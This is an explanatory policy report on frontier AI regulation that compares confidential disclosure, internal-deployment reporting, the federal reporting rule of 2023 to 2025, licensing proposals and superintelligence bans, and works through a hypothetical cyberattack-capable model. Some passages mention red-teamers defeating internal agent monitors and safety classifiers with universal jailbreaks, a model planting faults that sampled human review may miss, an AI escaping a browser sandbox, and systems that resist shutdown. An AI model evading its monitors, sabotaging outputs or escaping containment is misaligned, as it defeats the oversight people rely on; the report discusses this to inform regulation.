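Outside experts bound to secrecy can carry out checks that the public can't and that governments often lack the staff for. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a researcher at METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), which the companies used to strengthen the filters. A written report alone would not have exposed these weaknesses,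 because the testers had to work with the systems themselves to find them.

Companies are more open with a reviewer who has promised confidentiality, but the public then has to trust that the reviewer would speak up about something serious. As one attempt at a compromise, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI remove confidential material but not findings it merely dislikes.

Kolt and colleagues matched recipients to three categories of information:

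- **Development and deployment**, which covers the design, data, computing power and objectives of current and planned training runs, as well as present and expected uses. Only governments receive this.
- **Risks and harms**, which covers the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts receive this.
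- **Mitigations**, which covers safeguards, monitoring, security standards, and the screening of staff and customers, including occasions when these measures failed. The recipients are the same as for risks and harms.

Other developers would be among the recipients, but the general public would not. A company would receive safety information only if it contributed its own, so that none could benefit from its rivals' candour while staying silent. The proposal would also require companies to file a complete incident report on any theft or leak of model weights, whereas today's state laws require a report only if someone is hurt.

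Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions makes the model safer and more useful, so the technique is both a safeguard and a trade secret. They illustrate the boundary with examples but do not define it, and a company that wanted to keep a technique from its competitors could usually find a reason to classify it as development.

### Reasons to withhold, and what to do about them

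Some details in a report can help attackers or expose trade secrets, and both are good reasons to keep those parts from the public. In the fictional report, the method that got 81 answers out of the released model is plainly dangerous to publish. Publishing the number 81 is much less dangerous, although attackers could learn from it that a week's effort would get results. A competitor could learn from a detailed report that a company has begun a large training run, or how it divides its computing power between research and customers.

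Four remedies are in common use or under discussion, and each works only for some kinds of secret.

**Summaries** give a result without the details behind it. They work well for numbers. For example, a company can publish the share of its computing power that goes to internal research without revealing how many chips it owns.

**Redaction** removes passages from a document. Readers can at least see that something is missing, and if the company describes what it took out, they can judge whether the reason for removing it makes sense.

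**Delaying disclosure** works for information that soon stops being sensitive. A software flaw is safe to discuss once its maker has fixed it, and a company's plans for a model lose their commercial value when the model comes out. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, and telling the public a little later. Delay doesn't help with knowledge about pathogens, which will be just as dangerous next year.

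**Secure channels** give the full details to a few trusted readers, using encrypted transfers and non-disclosure agreements. This largely keeps the details from competitors, but a collection of the most sensitive facts about every frontier model is worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises this concern about a federal information-sharing scheme from 2026. Kolt and colleagues would limit the damage by letting companies choose which participating agencies receive information about dangerous capabilities.

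Companies may also stay silent for reasons that deserve less sympathy, such as fear of embarrassment or of an honest report being used as evidence in a lawsuit. These fears still matter because, as Kolt and colleagues warn, an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

They suggest several ways to make honest reporting less risky for companies. Other developers and outside experts could receive anonymised reports, while trustworthy government recipients would see the names. (Removing the names may not conceal a company's identity, since a specialist can often recognise it by its tests.) Legislation could also protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. ARI disagrees and would give developers no immunity for complying, although it would never let the regulator penalise them merely for making a truthful disclosure.

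The disagreement is partly about what the legal protection should cover. A rule that stopped plaintiffs from using a company's safety report against it would encourage candour. If the rule also shielded the company from liability for the harm the report describes, the company would have less reason to prevent that harm. Kolt and colleagues do not specify which version they mean, but the case for the narrower one is much stronger.

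### Reporting on models inside the company

Outsiders can try a model once a company releases it, but when only employees use a model, outsiders have to rely entirely on what the company reports. The quarterly summaries under the state laws are meant to help, but the acts specify little about what the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to supply that detail.

A newer definition counts a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks. These are tasks that shape the company's own research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Earlier writers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The newer definition seems better, because a coding model that is also sold to the public can still corrupt its developer's next training run.

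The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a company would report | Why it might object | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; share of internal computing they use | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Approximate figures for the public; details to regulators |
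| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; how much of their work humans review | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism | General description for the public; specifics to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; whether testers tried to make a model fool its monitors, and how | Shows attackers, or a misaligned model, where the gaps are | Redacted public version; encrypted transfer of the rest |
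| Governance | Forbidden uses; how many employees have access, and how senior they are; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes weak procedures, which rivals can cite to excuse their own | Summary for the public; confidential outside review |

Companies already volunteer some of this information. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Anthropic has reported that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before releasing the model widely inside the company, and that staff who used it were four times as productive on average. These facts are useful, but each company chose which ones to share, so nobody can compare them across companies.

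For companies that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last is the most valuable because companies must answer it with a number, while they can answer the other three with reassuring prose like the short statement about biology.

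One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of their models changes significantly. A section in the system card would be more convenient for developers, but it would miss internal work unconnected to a particular release. If little has changed, the report can be short and mostly reaffirm the last one. But changes that count as significant may come so often that companies rush the reports.

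The proposal is weakest on verification. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but they think the developer would have little incentive to mislead because its public framework leaves a written record. That seems optimistic, since a record of false statements only hurts a company if someone finds out what was true. Their example of a remedy is more convincing. In 2026, METR published the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their strongest internal models.

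ARI focuses on one internal use of AI, automating AI research, and wants a confidential federal channel for reporting it. It gives three reasons for singling out this use. First, automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous field. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting should be set up before it is needed. Third, experts disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI systems will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and a few companies hold the evidence that could settle the dispute. ARI's blueprint also goes well beyond reporting, with binding safety standards and emergency powers to halt a model.

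The reports would follow the example of American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and announce major events within days. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The filings would be based on quantities that an auditor can check in the logs, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Estimates like "researcher-equivalent hours" could only supplement these quantities, because the company itself would be making the estimates.

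Each filing would also include the proportion of the AI's output that humans examine, which strongly affects their chance of catching a fault. If a model has planted faults in ten outputs and reviewers check a random 2% of all outputs, they have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing at least one of the faulty ones. If they check 20%, the chance is about 89%. Reviewers must also recognise the fault, so ARI's test of meaningful oversight includes whether they have the time and information to assess each action. It also includes whether they can step in before the output enters further research.

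The public would get summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus periodic government reports that combine the companies' figures. The filings themselves would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request federal records. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for errors they corrected in good faith.

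### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal government has already tried a confidential channel of this kind once. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models or intended to. The text in the Federal Register (2023) lists three subjects:

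- current and planned training, and how the company protects it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company did in response.

Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on four hazards: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure US state laws now use, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

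The order did not specify the form or level of detail of a red-team report, as Kolt and colleagues pointed out at the time. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

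This design has two advantages over the state laws. The government asks the questions, so a company can't get by with a vague summary of its own choosing, and the duty to report starts much earlier. In the hypothetical calendar for the state laws, a developer begins training on 10 January 2028, and the states may not hear of the model until 30 June 2028. Under this proposal, the same developer would have had to declare the run by 15 July 2027, nearly a year earlier, if it was already planning it then. But the proposal did not give the bureau power to block a run, whatever the answers.

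The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 83 hours per company per quarter, or two weeks' work for one person. The answers would have stayed confidential unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The initial notices were to arrive by e-mail. The bureau called the data "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it.

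In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the rule's use of computing thresholds. The rule's legal basis was more vulnerable. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to keep industry ready to support national defence. The bureau therefore had to justify asking about biological weapons and self-replication as a study of military supply. It argued that armed forces would depend on these models and needed to know whether they were reliable, and that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use them. According to Robusto's explainer for ARI, *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, some Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of the act.

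The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) and froze pending regulations, including this rule. Three days later he told his advisers to identify any actions under Biden's order that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The duty had lasted less than 15 months and produced one survey, whose answers the public has no right to see. Trump could end the duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order.

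Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, and agencies are to build a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order prohibits any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service identifies a potential gap in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It also expects that those who take part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, which gives companies with something to hide a reason not to participate.

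## How does a duty to report differ from a licence or a ban?

Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, the Commerce Department would have known about large training runs months in advance but could not have prevented them. The three state acts put officials in a similar position when a company releases a model. Under a licensing law, an authority would decide whether the training or the release could go ahead, whereas under a ban nobody could permit it.

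People who favour one of these rules over another often disagree about who can judge whether a model is safe. Under a duty to report, the company still decides, but outsiders get information that helps them check its judgement and protect themselves. Supporters of licensing think that a company has too much to gain from a release to be trusted with the decision, and that officials could do better. Supporters of a ban think that nobody can yet tell whether a model is safe, or that a mistake would be so terrible that no test result should be enough to allow the model.

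A licensing system must let an authority examine the model or the company and refuse permission. Making it illegal to operate without filing, as New York's registration rule does, is not enough to turn a filing requirement into a licence. Stop power is the legal power of an authority or a court to halt the training, use or release of a model. It differs from licensing because a government can have it without making every company ask for permission first. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met.

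The table compares the rules in their pure form, though actual proposals often mix them.

| | Reporting duty | Licence | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company release a model if the state does nothing? | Yes, if it files or publishes what the law requires | No | No, if the ban covers the model; otherwise yes |
| Who decides about a particular model? | The company | The authority | The legislature, for the whole class; an agency or court decides which models belong to it |
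| Who must prove what? | The state must prove that a report is missing, late or false | The company must show that the model meets the standard | The state must prove that the model belongs to the class; evidence of safety is no defence |
| When does the state act? | After it receives the report, often after release | Before training, release or both | Before the model exists, by making the rule; later, to enforce it |
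| What must the state know to act well? | What to ask, and whether the answers are true | Whether this model is safe enough | Whether the whole class is too dangerous, and how to recognise a member |
| What counts as a breach? | Silence or a false statement; in the state acts, also breaking one's own framework | Going ahead without approval, or breaking its conditions | Doing the forbidden thing, however carefully |
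| Which error is more likely? | A dangerous release | A safe model delayed or refused | A useful model that nobody may build |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is common with dangerous capabilities. The fictional biology test in the previous section, for example, could not establish whether the model was above or below the danger threshold. Under a reporting duty, the company could publish that result and release the model anyway. If a licence required the company to show that the model was below the threshold, the company could not release it without better evidence.

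A simple calculation shows why companies and officials tend to make opposite errors. Suppose that releasing a model brings society $1 billion in benefits if it is safe and costs $50 billion if it is dangerous, and that the probability of danger is p. Release is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 50

which means that p must be below 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose the company collects all the benefit but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, because victims may struggle to prove their case and a bankrupt company can't pay them. It would release the model at any p below 1/6, or about 17%. Between 2% and 17%, it would release a model that society would be better off without.

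An official might make the opposite mistake, because the public would blame the official for a disaster but few people would notice the benefits of a model that never came out. An official who counts only a tenth of those benefits will refuse any model with a p above about 0.2%, including many worth releasing. The numbers are invented, and real officials may also come under pressure from industry to approve too much. A reporting duty, by contrast, leaves the decision with the company. It can make a dangerous release more expensive for the company, since customers may leave and victims can use the report as evidence.

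### The same choice in securities law

American legislators faced this choice over the sale of shares. In 1911, Kansas passed a law that made companies get permission from the state bank commissioner before selling securities there. The commissioner could refuse a company if its business plan seemed unfair or if he did not expect its shares to earn a fair return. Other states adopted similar "merit review", in which officials judge the merits of an offering as well as whether it is described honestly.

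Congress took a different approach in the Securities Act of 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and management, and give buyers a prospectus with the main facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks these documents. It can stop a sale if the statement is false or incomplete, but not because the shares are a bad investment. A company with no product or revenue may offer shares to the public if it discloses those facts. The act also makes it illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved an investment's merits.

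When Apple first offered shares to the public in December 1980, federal rules let it sell them once it had made its disclosures. Massachusetts officials, who also reviewed the merits of offerings, considered the shares too risky for the price and barred their sale to ordinary investors in the state. Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the decision is a standard example of a wrongly blocked offering. Judging merit review by this one case would be unfair, because the worthless offerings that officials blocked did not become famous companies. In 1996, Congress ended state merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

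Under California's SB 53, as under the federal Securities Act, officials don't judge the product. The Securities Act is stricter in one respect, because a company can't complete a sale of securities until its registration statement takes effect, by default 20 days after filing, and the SEC can use that time to find errors. An AI developer in California can publish its transparency report at the moment of release, and SB 53 doesn't let anyone halt the release if the report is false.

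Disclosure works best when the people at risk can use the information to avoid the risk, which limits the parallel with AI. A buyer who reads a prospectus and makes a bad choice mostly loses his own money, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or read its report, and reading it might not have protected them.

### What the licensing proposals would require

Licensing proposals differ in whether they require permission for a company, a training run, a data centre or the release of a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences for deploying a frontier model and possibly for developing one. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

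"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" treats reporting as a foundation for stronger rules rather than a substitute for them. Governments, companies and outside experts would first develop safety standards. Regulators would need registration, reporting and whistleblower protections to see what developers were doing. Either a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations or an authority that issued licences would then make companies comply. These options differ mainly in timing, because a supervisor punishes a company that has already broken a standard, while a licensing authority can check before the company goes ahead.

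Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly. The last reason supports licensing most directly, since no later penalty can recover a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them. But they also warn against overregulation and concede that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law. That would be a serious defect in a licensing law, because a company has to know whether it needs a licence before it starts work.

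In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. These conditions mostly concern how a company works, and the framework doesn't specify how well a particular model would have to perform.

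The same senators later proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A testing requirement amounts to licensing only if the government can block a release because of the result.

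The most extensive licensing scheme comes from ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licences:

- A **training licence** for models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut down a model that proved unacceptably dangerous.
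- A **compute licence** for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An **application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The compute licence would reach much further than the training licence. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to train a model of 10^25 operations. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies have used for AI training since 2022, have a combined rated speed that high. The compute licence would therefore cover many operators that have no prospect of training a frontier model alone. But it could also help the regulator notice a developer who was renting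 computing power from several of them to avoid the training licence.

ControlAI would combine these licences with bans that apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers would be forbidden to build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment or improve other AI systems. They would also be forbidden to build a system without a "safety case", a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. A regulator could punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting the system and pursuing criminal charges. Read literally, the ban on systems that improve other AI would prohibit some current practices, such as OpenAI's use of Codex to debug the training of new Codex versions.

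The fullest licensing bill in Congress is the MONITOR Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The act would leave stronger state laws in place. Two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a licensing regime.

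Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, a post from 13 September, praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to make it compulsory. He compared leaving AI companies to regulate themselves with Congress's failure to regulate social media. On 8 October, MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports, he said he did not expect voluntary restraint to last because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors.

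This argument also counts against relying on a reporting duty alone. If one company reports a danger and delays its model, a rival can report the same danger and release its model anyway. Licensing would hold both to the same standard. But the problem Schiff described is industry-wide and global, and an American licence would not stop a foreign competitor from releasing its model outside the United States.

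Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

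Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would license AI companies as well as their riskiest products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework for a National AI Charter Act that she released on 1 October 2026. She had not introduced it as a bill by late November. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, while a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. They would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before releasing them. Federal inspectors could later order an emergency shutdown.

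Jayapal's framework is modelled on the chartering of national banks. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed it and argued that AI companies should have to accept public conditions before they operate, as banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants already do. The framework's conditions go far beyond dangerous capabilities. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. Their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and they could not own search engines or social media businesses. Because a licence can carry almost any condition, supporters can use one law to pursue several goals. But a company could then lose its right to operate for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the framework doesn't define an "AI company".

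### Proposals to ban or pause superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses of Congress in September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They want to permanently prohibit superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across most intellectual tasks.

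The bill combines the permanent ban with a moratorium. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and that companies would have to suspend advanced development until regulators set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that violated the law and imprison their executives for decades. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

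The definition of superintelligence determines how much the bill would prohibit, and published accounts emphasise different parts of it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that covers systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance, and systems capable of dominating humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

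If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox in a laboratory. The ban would be much narrower if a model had to meet all the criteria. The accounts also differ on whether the permanent ban covers development or only release. This matters because a model can cause harm before it is released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

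Another problem with banning a capability is that a company may discover the capability only when it tests a model it has already built. The moratorium in the Sanders bill and the training licences in ControlAI's plan would both address this by letting the state act earlier, based on development work or computing power.

Other proposals avoid the problem by banning a method. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, whose description is based on news reports, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system or disabled its safeguards could face criminal penalties. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat elected to the Senate in November 2026, would ban superintelligence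 and recursive self-improvement.

Some campaigners want to halt frontier AI development. The advocacy group Irreplaceable launched a campaign for this in December 2026, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made a similar case in a March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

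Sanders supports a permanent ban because many of the most knowledgeable people say humans cannot control the technology. If he is right, a licensing authority could not honestly approve a superintelligent model, and disclosure would only alert people to a danger they could not escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the companies themselves see a good chance that success would end human life, and he compared continuing their work to playing Russian roulette.

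Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the danger is serious but rejects a ban. In a blog post of 30 November 2026, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to slow development instead, with independent tests and government power to block unsafe models. Casar answered that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

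The disagreement depends mostly on whether companies can build such AI safely, since few people would want the benefits of a system they expected to lose control of. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building it safely was impossible. The separate worry about authoritarian states is a stronger objection to a ban in one country than to an international agreement that governments could verify. As of 4 December 2026, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which competing ideas could make it into final legislation.

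### One model under three rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a frontier model in February and plans to release it on 1 April. On 1 March, its testers remove the model's refusals and ask ten programmers with no hacking experience to use it to break into a laboratory copy of a water utility's control system. Eight succeed, compared with one in a comparison group of ten who have only a search engine. So far, only the company knows that the model gives real help with a cyberattack.

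**Under a reporting duty** like California's, the company doesn't have to tell anyone on 1 March, because nothing has happened that counts as a critical safety incident. The state laws' definition mostly requires actual harm. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, lacks this condition. The company may warn the utility, improve the safeguards or do neither. An employee responsible for safety who reasonably believes that the model poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger may go to the state attorney general. The attorney general can look into whether the company has broken the law but can't use SB 53 to delay the release.

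The company may also have an argument for leaving the result out of its transparency report, because humans directed the attacks in the test and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk seems to exclude such attacks. But if the company's published framework promises safeguards against helping with them, it has to provide those safeguards or risk a penalty of up to $1 million.

On 1 April, the company decides to release the model with filters and account monitoring, and publishes its report the same day. If the report includes the finding, water utilities can check their systems and customers can decide not to buy, but attackers can also try to get past the filters. The attorney general can sue if the report is false or the company breaks its framework, but the model stays on the market.

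**Under a licence** for release, the company can't launch on 1 April unless the authority has approved the model. The company must submit its test results, including those from the water utility test, and evaluators run tests of their own. Depending on the statute, the authority might approve the model, approve it only for vetted security professionals, or refuse until the safeguards improve. It could also warn water utilities while it considers the application, weeks before any attacker gets access. If the authority refuses, the company can change the model and reapply, or challenge the decision in court. Releasing the model without approval would be a breach even if nobody misused it.

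The licence doesn't guarantee a correct decision. If the company hides the finding and the evaluators have too little time to discover it, the authority may approve a dangerous model, and customers may trust the model more because of the approval. A licence that covers only release would also let the company keep using the model internally. Under ControlAI's scheme, the company would have needed permission before training began, and the regulator could order a shutdown.

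**Under a ban**, the result depends on whether the model falls within the forbidden class. Suppose a statute banned any model that met the Sanders bill's criterion on entering secured systems without authorisation. The company could not release the model with better filters, because the ban would apply to the capability itself. No official could make an exception, even for a water utility that wanted to find its own weaknesses before an attacker did. The company could only try to remove the capability or argue that the definition did not cover its model. If it released the model anyway, prosecutors would have to prove that the model belonged to the class, but not that it had harmed anyone.

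If the ban covered only models that met several criteria together, this one might fall outside it. The company could then release it on 1 April, and would not have to report the finding unless another law required it. A moratorium like the one in the Sanders bill could still delay the release until regulators had set their requirements.

Under a ban, a company that reports its test result may be confessing to a crime, which gives it a strong reason not to run the test at all. To enforce the ban, the state would need to learn about the test through inspections, whistleblowers or a separate reporting duty.

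Suppose the testers were wrong because their laboratory copy lacked a defence that real water utilities have. Under the reporting duty, the company publishes a correction, but it has lost some customers because of the false alarm. Under the licence, it loses several weeks repeating the test and submitting the new result. Under the ban, it has to convince an enforcement agency or a court that its model was never illegal, and a cautious company will keep the model switched off until then.

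## Which rules lie between reporting and licensing?

Many rules require more from a company than a report but let it release a model without first getting permission. Some require the company to reduce a danger as well as describe it. Others let an official or a judge halt a model that turns out to be too dangerous. It is more useful to sort these rules by who can stop a release, on what grounds and by what procedure, than by what they are called. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has "transparency" in its full title but would let an official shut a model down.

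| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who could stop a model | Ground | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Nobody, under the act itself | None | None |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | A state court | A breach of the act, such as releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The attorney general sues |
| AI Act (European Union) | In force | The European Commission | A breach of the act or a serious risk | The Commission decides; the company can go to the EU courts |
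| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. | A near-term risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | The Commerce Department must ask the judge first |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Introduced, under revision | The Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary issues an order; the company can then seek a hearing and court review |
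| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger | Government evaluators test the model before the company uses or releases it |

### SB 1047: duties before training

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Many of its duties applied before training started. By then a developer had to have:

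- protections against theft and misuse of the model;
- the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- a written safety protocol, including its tests and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, with a redacted copy for the public and the attorney general.

After building the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. Cyberattacks counted even if a human carried them out using precise instructions from the model, whereas SB 53 seems to leave such attacks out. The developer then had to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release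 the model or use it internally for anything except training and testing.

This was a safety standard, and a company could break it while being honest. But no official had to approve a model. The company judged the risk first, and if the attorney general disagreed, he could sue and ask for an injunction. In the water utility example, he could have stopped the 1 April launch if he had heard about the test in time and persuaded a judge that the danger met the bill's threshold.

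"Reasonable care" is vague, but the bill told courts to consider the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of firms building similar models. A company that did much less than its rivals would have fared badly in court, but if the whole industry was careless, the comparison would have helped every company.

Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Lawmakers had already softened the bill that August by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting these penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

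Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

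Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold can't have been decisive by itself, since exactly a year after vetoing the bill he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The objection is stronger against a demanding law, which would impose far more than paperwork on the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold. His objection that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used is good for a model that screens job applicants. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where an attacker could get dangerous help from an ordinary chatbot.

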